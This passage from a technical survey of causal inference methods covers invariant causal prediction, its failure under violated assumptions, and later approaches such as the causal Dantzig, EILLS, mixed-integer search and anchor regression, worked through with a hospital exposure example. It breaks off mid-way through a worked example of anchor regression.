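Mogensen and colleagues derived a formula for what ICP returns with unlimited data. It assumes that there are no hidden variables, that the environment does not act directly on Y, and that the distribution is faithful, meaning that independences in the data come from the causal structure and not from exact cancellation. Under these assumptions, ICP returns a parent of Y exactly when the environment acts directly on that parent or on another cause of Y that the parent directly causes. In hospitals F and G, the environment acts only on traffic, which exposure does not cause, so ICP cannot return exposure. In the example for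 Theorem 3, the environment acts on exposure, and traffic is a direct cause of exposure, so ICP returns both.

A non-empty list can also leave out a parent, for the same reason. Suppose a second pollutant Q also harms the lungs, and the environments change exposure directly but change Q only through a measured cause of Q. ICP then returns exposure alone. A regression of Y on exposure alone leaves Q in the residual, and the variance of Q differs between environments, so the returned list is not an invariant set. An analyst who wants a stable prediction rule should build it on one of the accepted sets, not on the returned list.

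### Why the smallest invariant set need not be the parents

Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, examines when the smallest accepted set can be treated as the parents of Y, without taking the intersection. Patel first proves that the parents are almost never the only invariant set. Given its parents, Y varies only through its own noise, which is independent of every variable that Y does not affect. Adding such variables to the parents therefore leaves the conditional distribution of Y unchanged, as with {X₁, X₃} in the table.

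Patel then states two conditions on the environments. Under descendant activation, the distribution of Y given a set of variables differs between environments whenever the set contains a direct or indirect effect of Y. Under parent activation, it differs whenever the set omits a parent of Y. If both conditions hold and nobody intervenes on Y, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain every parent and no effect of Y, so the set of parents is the unique smallest invariant set.

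This theorem is correct, but mostly because its conditions nearly restate its conclusion. Parent activation alone makes the parents the unique smallest invariant set, because it means every invariant set contains all of them. Hospitals A and B from the earlier example violate descendant activation, because exposure together with the marker passes the invariance test, yet {X₁} is still the only smallest invariant set. Under parent activation, the intersection of all invariant sets also equals the parents, so ICP would give the same answer with unlimited data.

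A more serious problem is that the condition Patel offers as sufficient for parent activation does not guarantee it. The condition requires that each parent's distribution given the other parents change in some environment, and that this change not cancel out in the distribution of Y. Hospitals F and G meet it, because the variance of exposure, the only parent, rises from 2 to 5 and the variance of Y rises from 3 to 6. But {X₃} omits that parent and is invariant, so parent activation fails, and {X₁} and {X₃} are both minimal. Reading the clause about cancellation as covering every set that omits a parent would make it repeat parent activation. An analyst therefore cannot infer from visible changes in the parents that the smallest accepted set is causal. In F and G, Mogensen and colleagues' union of the minimal sets is {X₁, X₃}, which correctly contains only causes of Y but does not distinguish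 the direct cause from the indirect one.

Choosing the smallest set is also riskier in finite samples, because one wrongly accepted small set determines the answer. Patel simulated data with 1,000 predictors, four of them parents, and screened the predictors before testing. With 2,000 samples, the smallest-set rule averaged 0.62 false causes per run and the intersection returned none. With 1,000 samples, the intersection averaged 0.38 false causes, because the test sometimes rejected the true parents. Each average comes from only eight simulated datasets. In another simulation, without parent activation, the intersection was close to empty, which is safer than returning false causes.

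### Violated assumptions

The coverage theorem applies to any truly invariant set, whether or not it consists of the parents. A violation can therefore do harm by leaving invariant sets that contain the wrong variables, or by leaving no invariant set at all. In the second case, ICP avoids false claims only if the tests are powerful enough to reject every candidate set. The table gives results for four examples.

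| Violation | Sets still invariant | Output with unlimited data | Does coverage of the parents survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention on Y | none | every set rejected | only with powerful tests |
| Hidden confounder, with wind direction measured | {wind}, {wind, exposure} | wind | no, but the error is an indirect cause |
| Linear test of a curved relation | none | every set rejected | only with powerful tests |
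| Environments defined by the marker | {marker}, {exposure, marker} | marker | no |

In the original hospital model, with exposure X₁ and marker X₂, an intervention on Y could raise the variance of V from 1 in hospital A to 2 in another hospital. The residual variance given exposure alone would then also be 1 in one hospital and 2 in the other, and every other set would fail too. Peters and colleagues argue that coverage survives in this situation, because an ideal test rejects every set and ICP makes no claim. This protection depends entirely on the test's power, which the coverage theorem does not require when its assumptions hold. With 400 patients per hospital and Method II at α = 5%, by a standard approximation, the test almost always rejects the empty set and {X₁}, whose residual variances differ clearly between hospitals. But it accepts {X₂} more than 80% of the time, because the residual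 variances around the pooled line are 0.67 and 0.76. ICP then reports the marker as a cause of inflammation in about four samples out of five. With 10,000 patients per hospital, the test rejects {X₂} as well.

If the analyst can assume that at most m environments involve an intervention on Y, Peters and colleagues suggest testing a weaker hypothesis, where a set passes if it is invariant across some group of environments that leaves out at most m of them. This restores coverage even if the analyst doesn't know which environments are affected. The weaker test needs many environments to be useful, since with two environments and m = 1 every set passes.

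A hidden variable that affects Y is harmless if it is unrelated to the observed parents and has the same distribution in every environment, because it then acts as part of the noise. A hidden confounder, however, can make ICP return the wrong variable. In the wind-and-housing model, where X₁ = I + H and Y = X₁ + H + V, suppose that wind direction I is a measured predictor whose variance is 1 in one region and 4 in another. The true parent, exposure, fails the invariance test because its slope differs between the regions. Wind alone passes, with slope 1 and residual variance 5. Wind and exposure together also pass, because their difference equals H and the regression becomes Y = 2X₁ − I + V. ICP therefore returns wind, which is only an indirect cause. The confidence region for the exposure coefficient contains zero and values near 2, but not the causal value of 1. If the analyst used wind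 only to define the environments, exposure would be the sole predictor and every set would fail.

Wind is at least a cause of inflammation. Peters and colleagues prove more generally that, with unlimited data, ICP outputs only ancestors of Y (its direct or indirect causes), even if the parents are not invariant. If an invariant set contains non-ancestors of Y, we can remove one that causes nothing else in the set, and the remaining set is still invariant. Repeating this leaves an invariant set of ancestors, which must contain ICP's output because that output is the intersection of all invariant sets. In finite samples, a valid test accepts this set of ancestors with probability at least 1 − α, so with at least that probability the output contains only ancestors. The result requires a faithful distribution, a test of the whole conditional distribution of Y, and environments that nothing in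 the system causes. It also gives no finite-sample protection if no invariant set exists, as the marker example with 400 patients shows.

This result does not cover a wrong functional form, because a linear test does not examine the whole conditional distribution. Let Y = X₁² + V, and suppose that exposure, X₁, has mean 0 in both hospitals but variance 1 in one and 4 in the other. The best linear fit on exposure has slope 0 in both hospitals, but its residual variance is 3 in one and 33 in the other, so the test rejects the true parent. If the marker assay is almost perfect, with Var(W) = 0.01, the marker, X₂, predicts Y with a slope close to 1 and nearly the same small error in both hospitals. Even with several thousand patients per hospital, the test usually accepts {X₂}, and ICP reports the marker as a cause of Y when it is an effect. Peters and colleagues expect nonlinearity to make ICP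 reject the whole model. An ideal test would do so in this example, but an accurate proxy for Y can pass when the sample is much too small to detect the remaining difference between hospitals.

Defining environments by an effect of Y is a worse problem, because a larger sample does not fix it. When an analyst splits patients by their marker readings, {X₁} fails, as explained earlier, but the marker, {X₂}, is exactly invariant, because the environment adds no information about Y once the marker is known. The empty set fails too, so ICP returns the marker. The environment may have causes of its own, as when wealthier patients choose certain hospitals. Mogensen and colleagues show that minimal invariant sets still contain only ancestors of Y in that case, provided that the environment is a direct or indirect cause of Y.

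### Simulations and yeast experiments

The simulations in which ICP kept its false selections near or below 5% also included one of these violations, because Peters and colleagues chose the intervened variables at random and the target, Y, could be among them. The result is reassuring about interventions on Y, although many of the simulated changes were large and therefore easy to detect. All the models were linear with Gaussian noise, and none had hidden confounders.

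ICP was best at recovering the exact set of parents in 23 scenarios, compared with 14 for a graph search that used the known targets of the interventions and 3 for one that ignored the interventions. LiNGAM won more often than ICP, which is surprising because it relies on non-Gaussian noise and the noise here was Gaussian. Pooling the two environments makes the combined noise non-Gaussian, but Peters and colleagues know of no theory that justifies using LiNGAM on such data. No single feature of the scenarios, such as sample size or number of variables, explained which method did best.

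Peters and colleagues checked ICP's predictions against real interventions in yeast. They treated 160 samples of ordinary yeast as one environment and pooled deletion strains as the other. They divided the strains into three blocks and, when testing whether a gene was a cause, used only the two blocks that did not contain its deletion. They also left out any strain that lacked the target gene, since deleting it would intervene on Y. They counted a predicted pair as correct if deleting the supposed cause moved the target's activity into the highest or lowest 1% of its usual range.

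ICP got six of eight pairs right, which is unlikely to be luck, since random guessing would get more than four right less than once in a thousand attempts. The eight strongest predictions of each rival method included one or two correct pairs. This is good evidence that ICP finds real effects, but indirect effects also meet the criterion, so the result cannot show that the reported genes are parents. The results also don't match the nominal guarantee. With α = 1% across all targets, even one false pair should be rare, but two of the eight failed the check. Peters and colleagues list hidden variables, nonlinear relations and unintended effects of the deletions as possible reasons. The check could also be wrong, because it relies on a single measurement for each deletion.

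The results also depend on a safeguard against wrong models. Peters and colleagues made no prediction for a target unless at least one set had a p-value above 0.1. When they lowered this threshold to 0.01, Method II predicted 21 pairs, of which 9 were correct. When they kept the original threshold but screened with the Lasso instead of boosting, 5 of 8 were correct. All these rates are well above chance, but the drop from 75% to 43% with the lower threshold suggests that poorly fitting models produce many of the false pairs. The safeguard would not have prevented most of the errors in the example with 400 patients, where the marker usually fits well.

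Mogensen and colleagues applied their search for ancestors to the same data and predicted 23 pairs, of which 7 were correct. They got one more correct pair than ICP and 14 more false ones, which fits their method's greater dependence on powerful tests. They did not run the search for 3,631 of the 6,170 genes, because the activity of those genes did not differ enough between ordinary and deletion strains to pass their very strict threshold.

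*Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation* (2016), by Meinshausen, Hauser and colleagues, provides software for ICP and "some validation" of it. Three of its six authors, Meinshausen, Peters and Bühlmann, had proposed ICP, so the paper extends their own evidence rather than independently replicating it.

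## Invariance tests for nonlinear models, hidden confounders and many predictors

ICP's coverage theorem requires a valid test of the true causal set. Methods I and II are valid if Y depends linearly on its causes and no hidden confounder affects both Y and those causes. Running them on every set of predictors is feasible only when there are few predictors. Later methods relax these conditions, usually one at a time. Some keep a weaker form of ICP's protection against false causes. Others try to recover all the causes and give no protection when the environments differ too little.

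### Nonlinear relations

In the earlier example of a curved relation, a large enough sample would have exposed the marker as a false cause. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, construct a case in which more data do not help. In terms of exposure X₁ and a marker X₂, it reads

Y = X₁ + 0.5X₁² + V

X₂ = Y + 0.5X₁² − X₁ + W,

where V and W are independent Gaussian noise terms with variance 0.5. Substituting the first equation into the second gives X₂ = X₁² + V + W, and therefore Y = X₁ + 0.5X₂ + 0.5(V − W). Since V − W is independent of V + W, the linear regression of Y on both predictors has coefficients 1 and 0.5 and residual variance 0.25 in every hospital, however much exposure varies. No other set passes a linear test, so ICP reports the marker as a cause even with unlimited data. The coefficients have to be finely tuned for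 this to happen exactly, but the example shows that a large sample does not make linear ICP safe for curved relations.

The remedy is to test the whole conditional distribution. A set S is invariant if Y is independent of the environment label E given X_S, meaning that once we know a patient's values of the predictors in S, knowing the hospital gives us no more information about Y. E may also be continuous, such as a date, but it must be neither a direct cause nor an effect of Y. In the example, exposure alone and exposure with the marker are both invariant, so the intersection is exposure. The proof of the coverage theorem applies without changes, provided that the analyst has a valid test of conditional independence.

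Heinze-Deml and colleagues compare six kinds of test:

- **Residual distribution.** Fit one flexible model of Y to the pooled data, then test whether its residuals have the same distribution in every environment. This generalizes Method II.
- **Target prediction.** Predict Y from X_S with and without the environment label, and test whether the label reduces the error on held-out data.
- **Environment prediction.** Predict the label from X_S with and without Y, and make the same comparison.
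- **Quantile prediction.** Estimate a quantile of Y given X_S, such as the 90th percentile, and test whether the same share of observations exceeds it in every environment. Repeat for several quantiles.
- **Residual prediction.** Regress Y on X_S, then test whether the rescaled residuals still depend on X_S or the environment.
- **Kernel test.** Measure the dependence between Y and E that remains given X_S, using functions that respond to many forms of dependence.

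Some of these tests miss certain differences completely. Target prediction cannot detect a change in the noise variance, because knowing the environment does not improve a prediction of the mean. Like Method II, the residual distribution test can miss a change in slope, as an example from *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* shows. Suppose Y = X₁ + V, where X₁ is exposure, and a home monitor measures exposure with error U. Exposure has variance 1 in the first hospital and 4 in the second, while U has variance 4 in the first and 1 in the second. The slope of Y on the monitor reading is then 0.2 in the first hospital and 0.8 in the second. The pooled slope is 0.5, and the residual 0.5X₁ − 0.5U + V has variance 2.25 in both. The test accepts the monitor reading at any sample size. It also accepts {exposure}, so ICP returns an empty list. The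 optional correlation test in the R package would reveal the difference.

### Why no test of conditional independence is always valid

Some weakness is unavoidable. Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved, in a result that Heinze-Deml and colleagues cite, that no conditional independence test can control its false positive rate for all continuous distributions and still have power.

A simplified version for two hospitals shows why. Suppose that patients with the same exposure have different inflammation in hospitals A and B, so {X₁} is not invariant and a good test should reject it. Suppose we then write each exposure value in binary and set the 40th digit after the point to 0 for patients from A and 1 for patients from B. This changes no value by more than about a trillionth, but patients from different hospitals now never share an exposure value. A single, very jagged rule can therefore give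 the distribution of Y from exposure alone in both hospitals. {X₁} is now exactly invariant, so a valid test can reject it with probability at most α.

For any given test and sample size, we can overwrite a digit so far out that the probability of rejection hardly changes. The test therefore rejects the original, non-invariant set with probability at most α, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random with probability α.

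The argument fails if the analyst can rule out such jagged relations. It also fails for predictors with only a few possible values, because they have no spare digits, and for the empty set, where the analyst only has to compare the distribution of Y between environments. Every usable test therefore assumes that Y depends on X_S in some reasonably simple way, and the 95% guarantee of nonlinear ICP depends on that assumption. If the fitted curve is too smooth, some curvature remains in the residuals. This curvature differs between hospitals with different exposures, so the test rejects the true causes too often. A larger sample can make this worse, because the test can then detect smaller errors in the fit.

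Heinze-Deml and colleagues observed this in simulations with six variables, each of which served as the target in turn. For one target, raising the sample size from 2,000 to 5,000 made ICP less successful at finding the parents. The rate of false selections still stayed close to or below 5% on average for all six kinds of test. They acknowledge that this is partly luck. When a test wrongly rejects the true set, the output may still contain no false cause, either because the test also rejects every other set or because the accepted sets share no false cause.

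Power was low. Heinze-Deml and colleagues measured success by dividing the number of variables shared by the returned and true sets by the number in either, scoring 1 when both were empty. The average was about 0.4, but two of the six targets had no parents, so the empty set was correct for them. The best methods scored about a third for a target with one parent and about a tenth for a target with three. The residual distribution test did well most consistently when it used a flexible additive model and compared the centre and the spread of the residuals separately. Because linear tests have more power when the relation is linear, Heinze-Deml and colleagues suggest starting with linear ICP and trying a nonlinear version if it rejects every set, with α halved to allow for the two attempts.

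Heinze-Deml and colleagues also applied nonlinear ICP to United Nations data on fertility rates, with continents as environments and nine predictors. Three sets of predictors passed at α = 10%. One contained only mortality under age five, and the other two combined infant mortality with economic and social variables. The intersection was empty, but every accepted set included one of the two mortality rates. They call such a pair a defining set, meaning that, with 90% confidence, at least one of its members is a parent. When they tested the method on countries from a continent left out of the fit, its nominal 80% intervals contained the actual change in fertility from 1973 to 2008 in 88% of cases, compared with 61% for a random forest on all predictors. This supports using the intervals for prediction, but a causal interpretation also requires that continents affect fertility only through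 the nine measured predictors. That is hard to believe given how much religion and family policy differ between continents.

### Hidden confounders and the causal Dantzig

With a hidden confounder, the regression of Y on its true parents can change between environments, and then even a perfect test of conditional independence will reject them. The causal Dantzig, which Dominik Rothenhäusler, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed in 2019, relies on a different quantity that stays the same across environments.

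Take a linear structural causal model and let ε = Y − X·b* be everything in Y's equation apart from the measured parents, including the effect of H. Suppose that each environment differs from a baseline only by additive interventions, which add random amounts δ to the predictors' equations, independently of H and all other noise. The model is linear, so these amounts pass through the other equations and change the predictors from X⁰ to X⁰ + Mδ, where M is a fixed matrix. Nobody intervenes on Y or H, so ε does not change, and it has mean 0. Therefore

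E[Xε] = E[X⁰ε] + M·E[δ]·E[ε] = E[X⁰ε].

OLS assumes that E[Xε] is zero. With a hidden confounder it is not, but it has the same value in every environment. Writing ε as Y − X·b* and subtracting environment 1 from environment 2 removes the unknown value:

(E₂[XXᵀ] − E₁[XXᵀ])·b* = E₂[XY] − E₁[XY].

Everything except b* can be estimated from data, and the equation has a unique solution if the matrix on the left is invertible.

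This example adds the marker X₂ = Y + W to the wind-and-housing model, in which X₁ = I + H and Y = X₁ + H + V. All noise terms have variance 1 in the first region. In the second, wind direction I and the assay error W have variance 4.

| Moment | Region 1 | Region 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| E[X₁²] | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| E[X₁X₂] | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| E[X₂²] | 7 | 13 | 6 |
| E[X₁Y] | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| E[X₂Y] | 6 | 9 | 3 |

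The differences give two equations, 3b₁ + 3b₂ = 3 and 3b₁ + 6b₂ = 3, whose solution is b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0. These are the causal coefficients, although the analyst measured neither wind nor housing. OLS gives 0.6 for both predictors in region 1, and 0.83 and 0.31 in region 2. Two-stage least squares with the region as the instrument would not work, because the regions differ only in their variances, not in average exposure.

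The method needs enough variation between environments. If the assay were equally precise in both regions, E[X₂²] would be 10 in region 2, both equations would be 3b₁ + 3b₂ = 3, and the data could not separate exposure from the marker. Small differences between environments make the estimate imprecise. With exposure as the only predictor and 1,000 patients per region, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.04. If the variance of wind direction rose only from 1 to 1.2, the standard error would be about 0.5, as large as the bias of OLS in region 1.

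The causal Dantzig also needs the right kind of variation. Suppose the regions differ in housing instead of wind, so that H has variance 4 in region 2. With exposure as the only predictor, E[X₁²] again rises from 2 to 5, but E[X₁Y] rises from 3 to 9, so it returns 2 instead of 1. The analyst could not detect the error from this result, because one equation in one unknown always has a solution. A third environment would allow a check, since every pair of environments should give the same coefficients.

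NegDRO, a 2024 method by Wang and colleagues, looks for coefficients whose expected squared error is the same in every environment. According to *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*, it also requires additive interventions and a linear model of the whole system. Under those assumptions, the error of a coefficient vector b in environment 2 minus its error in environment 1 is

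(b − b*)ᵀ·(E₂[XXᵀ] − E₁[XXᵀ])·(b − b*),

because the terms that involve ε cancel. In the example, this is 3d₁² + 6d₁d₂ + 6d₂², where d₁ and d₂ are the errors in the two coefficients. It is zero only when both are zero, so equal risk identifies the causal coefficients here. The OLS rule from region 1 has error 0.6 there and 1.8 in region 2, whereas the causal rule has error 2 in both. NegDRO solves a nonconvex minimax problem to find such coefficients and does not explicitly select variables.

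Neither method keeps ICP's guarantee in its original form. The causal Dantzig can provide confidence intervals for the coefficients, which can be used to test whether a predictor is a parent, but only if the interventions are additive and change the predictors in enough different ways. When the environments are uninformative, ICP identifies fewer predictors as causes, whereas these methods may give non-causes a non-zero weight.

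### Graphs with latent variables

Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables*, examine which hidden variables damage invariance. A hidden variable on the path from exposure to inflammation, such as an unmeasured substance in the blood, does not damage invariance if it has the same equation in every environment. Exposure then counts as a direct cause of inflammation among the measured variables. With a hidden confounder, only what Peters and colleagues called weak invariance holds, meaning that Y's equation and the distribution of its noise are the same in every environment but the noise may depend on the predictors. In the wind-and-housing model, for example, ε = H + V has variance 2 in both regions even though the OLS slope changes.

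To use weak invariance, the analyst needs another way to estimate the coefficients, and Borriero and colleagues use instrumental variables. They then test whether the residuals have the same covariance matrix in every environment. In a simulation with eight observed predictors, five hidden variables, two instruments and 1,000 observations per environment, their procedure found the correct set of parents in 92% of 50 runs, compared with 18% for the version that ignores confounding.

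The gain is large, but the procedure does not have ICP's coverage. It chooses one accepted set instead of intersecting them all, using the Bayesian information criterion, which favors a close fit and penalizes extra coefficients. With the original hospitals A and B, {exposure} and {exposure, marker} both pass, and in large samples the criterion selects the second because it fits better. This problem did not arise in the simulations because the second environment changed the noise of every predictor, including those that are effects of the target.

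Borriero and colleagues also analysed measurements of signalling proteins in human cells. They found three parents for a pair of target proteins, then removed one, Jnk, from the data. The remaining two failed the ordinary test and passed the version with instruments, as the theory predicts. However, the researchers chose the instruments partly because a published network showed that they predicted one of the remaining parents, which does not establish that the instruments affect the targets by no other route.

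### A penalty instead of a list of tests

When there are many predictors, testing every set takes too long. Environment invariant linear least squares (EILLS), by Jianqing Fan, Cong Fang, Yihong Gu and Tong Zhang, replaces the tests with a single objective. If S is invariant and b contains its OLS coefficients, the residual Y − X·b is uncorrelated with every predictor in S in each environment. EILLS therefore minimizes

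average of E[(Y − X·b)²] + λ · sum over selected j of the average of (E[X_j(Y − X·b)])²,

where both averages are over environments, the selected predictors are those with non-zero coefficients, and λ is a penalty weight.

Hospitals A and E differ only in the precision of the marker assay. Pooled OLS gives exposure a coefficient of 0.71 and the marker 0.29, with an error of 0.71. The average product of the marker and the residual is 0.43 in A and −0.43 in E, so this rule incurs a penalty. The causal rule has an error of 1 and no penalty, so its objective is 1. With λ = 3, the best rule that uses both predictors has a higher objective, about 1.15. The penalty must apply only to selected predictors, because the causal rule's residual V is correlated with the marker in both hospitals, and penalizing that correlation would push the solution away from the causal coefficients.

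With hospitals A and B, however, EILLS selects the marker whatever the value of λ, because the coefficients (0.5, 0.5) incur no penalty and have error 0.5. ICP accepts the same set but returns only exposure, because it takes the intersection of all accepted sets. EILLS is guaranteed to exclude false causes only if the coefficients differ between environments for every set that contains a predictor correlated with the noise in Y. Under that condition, it can also recover all the parents, including ones that ICP would miss.

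Gu, Fang, Bühlmann and Fan extended this idea to nonlinear relations in 2025, using neural networks. If S is invariant and g is the correct regression function, the residual r = Y − g(X_S) is uncorrelated with every function of X_S in each environment, not just with the predictors themselves. One network represents g, and an adversary searches for a function h that the residual is correlated with. For a given environment, the largest value of

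2E[h(X_S)·r] − E[h(X_S)²]

over all functions h is the average squared value of E[r | X_S], which is zero exactly when g is the correct conditional mean there. The method, called FAIR, adds this quantity to the prediction error as a penalty. It handles a relation such as Y = X₁² + V without anyone having to specify the square.

The network in FAIR models only the regression function. The analyst supplies the candidate variables, such as exposure and the marker, and the method selects which to include. FAIR does not construct variables from images or text, which is a harder problem because learned features need not correspond to any variable in a causal model. It also checks only the conditional mean for invariance and, like EILLS, needs environments that reveal which candidates are not causes.

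*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* introduces another alternative, Bayesian invariant prediction. The method gives each predictor a hidden yes-or-no indicator and computes the posterior probability of each set of predictors. Its model assumes that Y has the same conditional distribution given the selected predictors in every environment. The posterior probabilities measure uncertainty about the choice of set but do not bound false selections, and computing them exactly again requires going through every set.

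The problem remains computationally hard when the tests are rewritten as a penalty. As noted earlier, Gu and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-empty set of predictors has the same non-zero coefficients in two environments. Minimizing the EILLS objective exactly would settle this. With a large enough λ, only invariant sets can minimize the objective, and any invariant set with non-zero coefficients has a smaller error than using no predictors. The solution is therefore non-zero exactly when such a set exists. So unless P = NP, no algorithm can minimize this objective quickly in all cases.

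### Mixed-integer search

*Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* aims to speed up typical searches but leaves this worst case unchanged. It scores each set by how much its OLS coefficients and residual variances differ between environments, with zero meaning that neither differs. Including the residual variances helps when the coefficients happen to agree. Suppose Y has variance 2 in both hospitals. The marker is Y plus noise of variance 2 in the first hospital, and Y/2 plus noise of variance 1.5 in the second. The slope of Y on the marker is 0.5 in both, but the residual variance is 1 in the first and 1.5 in the second. In a simulation close to this example, EILLS often selected the marker.

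The search gives each predictor a variable that is 1 if the predictor is in the set and 0 otherwise. A value of 0 forces the predictor's coefficients to zero. A value of 1 forces the residual to be uncorrelated with the predictor in each environment, so the coefficients must be those of OLS. For OLS coefficients, the residual variance is E[Y²] − Σ b_j·E[X_jY], which is linear in the coefficients b, so the score is a convex quadratic function of them. With both predictors in the set, the residual variance in hospital A is 2 − 0.5·1 − 0.5·2 = 0.5.

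The solver first allows the yes-or-no variables to take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the best score. It then fixes some variables at 0 or 1 and computes a new bound for each branch. If a branch's bound is no better than the score of the best set found so far, the solver can discard all the sets in that branch without examining them. If it stops early, the gap between the best set's score and the lowest remaining bound shows how far from optimal the answer could be. Coordinate descent is faster, adding or removing one predictor at a time until no single change improves the score, but it provides no such bound.

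The method has two versions with different guarantees. The first minimizes prediction error plus the invariance score and a penalty for each selected predictor. It recovers all the parents with probability at least 1 − 7/p, given large samples, sufficiently strong effects and informative environments. For ten predictors this bound is only 30%, so the guarantee is weak when there are few predictors. Like EILLS, this version would select the marker when given data from hospitals A and B.

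The second version is closer to ICP. For each predictor, it finds the lowest score among the sets that omit it, and reports the predictor as a cause if that score exceeds a threshold estimated by resampling. In large samples with a fixed number of predictors, the probability that every reported predictor is a parent is at least 1 − α. This result requires the search to find a truly invariant set that omits the predictor whenever one exists, and the threshold to account for all such sets.

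Coordinate descent can violate the first requirement by missing the best set. The reported score is then too high, and the method may declare a non-cause to be a cause. Leaving invariant sets out of the threshold calculation can lead to the same error by making the threshold too low. In ICP, by contrast, wrongly accepting extra sets can only reduce the number of discoveries.

Most of the reported comparisons used the faster search:

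| Experiment | Predictors | Environments | Observations in each | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver against coordinate descent | 10 to 50 | 3 | 200 | both |
| Recovery of all parents, against seven rivals | 5 to 100 | 10 | 500 | coordinate descent |
| Tests for individual causes | 10 | varied | 500 | coordinate descent |
| Light experiment | 11 | 3 to 10 | 1,000 | coordinate descent |

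In the first experiment, coordinate descent estimated the coefficients about as accurately as the exact solver. This is good evidence for the heuristic up to 50 predictors, at least on simulated data of this kind. The exact solver's running time rose steeply with the number of predictors, and each run had a limit of 180 seconds. The results for 100 predictors do not show that anyone can solve problems of that size exactly.

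The seven competing methods were EILLS, ICP, the causal Dantzig, Bayesian invariant prediction, NegDRO, IRM and CoCo, another penalty method. The mixed-integer approach recovered the parents more accurately as the number of predictors grew, and was the fastest method below 50 predictors. But the comparison favoured it in several ways. ICP and Bayesian invariant prediction first reduced the predictors to ten, and EILLS to fifteen. There were more parents than that from 30 predictors onward for the first two and from 40 for EILLS, so they could not recover every parent. The causal Dantzig and NegDRO assume additive interventions, but the simulated environments differed in which predictors influenced each other and how strongly. The mixed-integer approach also chose its penalties by predicting held-out environments, whereas several of the other methods ran with fixed settings.

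The tests for individual causes give a more direct comparison with ICP. All the methods reported no false causes in at least 95% of runs, and the mixed-integer tests found more of the four or five true parents, partly because they compare coefficients directly and so detect differences in slope that Method II can miss.

The light experiment used a computer-controlled tunnel with a coloured light source, two rotating polarizers and several sensors. The target was an infrared reading with five known causes: the three colour intensities and the two polarizer angles. With more environments, the first version of the method best balanced finding causes and avoiding false ones, even though it fits straight lines and the angles affect the reading nonlinearly. The second version made fewer false discoveries but also found fewer causes. FAIR, which can represent the nonlinear effects, found none of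 the five causes in runs of more than 1,000 seconds. Those runs used fewer training steps than usual and a faster schedule for choosing variables, so they show that FAIR is slow to train but do not show that its statistical principle fails.

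## Anchor regression: between least squares and instrumental variables

The methods so far identify the causes of Y or estimate their coefficients. An analyst who only wants good predictions at the next hospital may need neither, and the hospital example showed that using causal coefficients sacrifices accuracy unnecessarily when conditions shift only a little. Anchor regression fits one linear rule to all the predictors, and the analyst chooses a penalty weight γ so that the rule withstands shifts of the expected size.

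### The objective and its special cases

The method needs an anchor A, an observed variable that is not caused by X, Y or H and that produces differences within the training data. An anchor can be numerical, or it can label the environment, in which case the analyst codes it as a set of 0/1 variables. Take the residual Y − X·b of some rule b and regress it on A. The fitted values, written P_A(Y − X·b), are the part of the error that the anchor explains. If A labels hospitals, they are simply the mean residual in each hospital. Assuming that X and Y have mean zero, Rothenhäusler and colleagues choose the b that minimizes

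E[(Y − X·b − P_A(Y − X·b))²] + γ·E[(P_A(Y − X·b))²],

where both expectations are over the training distribution. With hospitals as the anchor, the first term is the variance of the residuals within hospitals. The second term is large if the rule predicts too high on average in some hospitals and too low in others.

Three values of γ give familiar methods:

- **γ = 0** removes the second term, so only variation within hospitals counts. This is the same as adjusting for the anchor, where the analyst regresses X and Y on A and fits the rule to what is left over.
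- **γ = 1** gives OLS. The two parts of the residual are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up to the ordinary squared error.
- **γ → ∞** gives 2SLS, because the second term outweighs everything else. Minimizing it means regressing P_A Y on P_A X, which is the second stage of 2SLS.

With one anchor and two predictors, many coefficient vectors can minimize the second term, in which case 2SLS has no unique answer. The limit of anchor regression is then the one with the smallest error on the training data.

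### Fitting the rule with ordinary software

The analyst can compute the estimate by transforming the data and running OLS. The transformed predictors and target are

X̃ = (X − P_A X) + √γ·P_A X

Ỹ = (Y − P_A Y) + √γ·P_A Y.

With hospitals as the anchor and γ = 4, each patient's values stay the same distance from their hospital's mean, while each hospital's mean moves to twice its original distance from the overall mean. The analyst then runs OLS on data in which the hospitals differ more than they really did. This transformation is only for fitting b. To predict for a new patient, the analyst applies b to the original predictors and does not need the anchor.

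Rothenhäusler and colleagues warn that the p-values and confidence intervals from this OLS fit are not valid, because there may be hidden confounding. When there are more predictors than observations, the analyst can run the Lasso on the transformed data instead. For discrete anchors with every environment weighted equally, Rothenhäusler and colleagues bound how far the Lasso version falls short of the best achievable value of the objective. The bound shrinks as the number of observations in the smallest environment grows, so adding patients only at the largest hospital does not tighten it.

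Economists had been using the same estimator since the 1950s, for a different purpose. Henri Theil introduced k-class estimators in 1958 as a family that includes OLS and 2SLS. Jakobsen and Peters (2020), in *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE*, write a member of the family with parameter κ between 0 and 1 as the minimizer of

OLS loss + κ/(1 − κ) · 2SLS loss.

The 2SLS loss is the part of the squared error that the anchor explains. The OLS loss already contains this part once, so the part's total weight is γ = 1 + κ/(1 − κ) = 1/(1 − κ). OLS corresponds to κ = 0, γ = 5 to κ = 0.8, and 2SLS to the limit as κ approaches 1.

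Economists wanted the causal coefficient, and a k-class estimator generally converges to it only if κ approaches 1 as the sample grows. With κ fixed at 0.8, the estimator generally won't converge to that coefficient, however large the sample. Jakobsen and Peters show that an estimator with fixed κ minimizes the worst-case prediction error under interventions of limited strength on the anchor. This reason to choose a value between OLS and 2SLS remains in large samples. An older reason, which disappears as the sample grows, is that 2SLS estimates vary widely from sample to sample when the instruments barely move the predictors, and estimators closer to OLS vary less.

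### A worked example

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the method with a model much like the earlier wind-and-housing one, but with a stronger confounder. In those terms, let A be 1 in a region downwind of a source of pollution and −1 in a region upwind, with equally many patients in each. Exposure X and inflammation Y follow

X = A + H + U

Y = X + 2H + V,

where H is poor housing, and H, U and V are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The causal coefficient is 1 and A is a valid instrument. The residual of a rule b is

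Y − bX = (1 − b)A + (3 − b)H + (1 − b)U + V.

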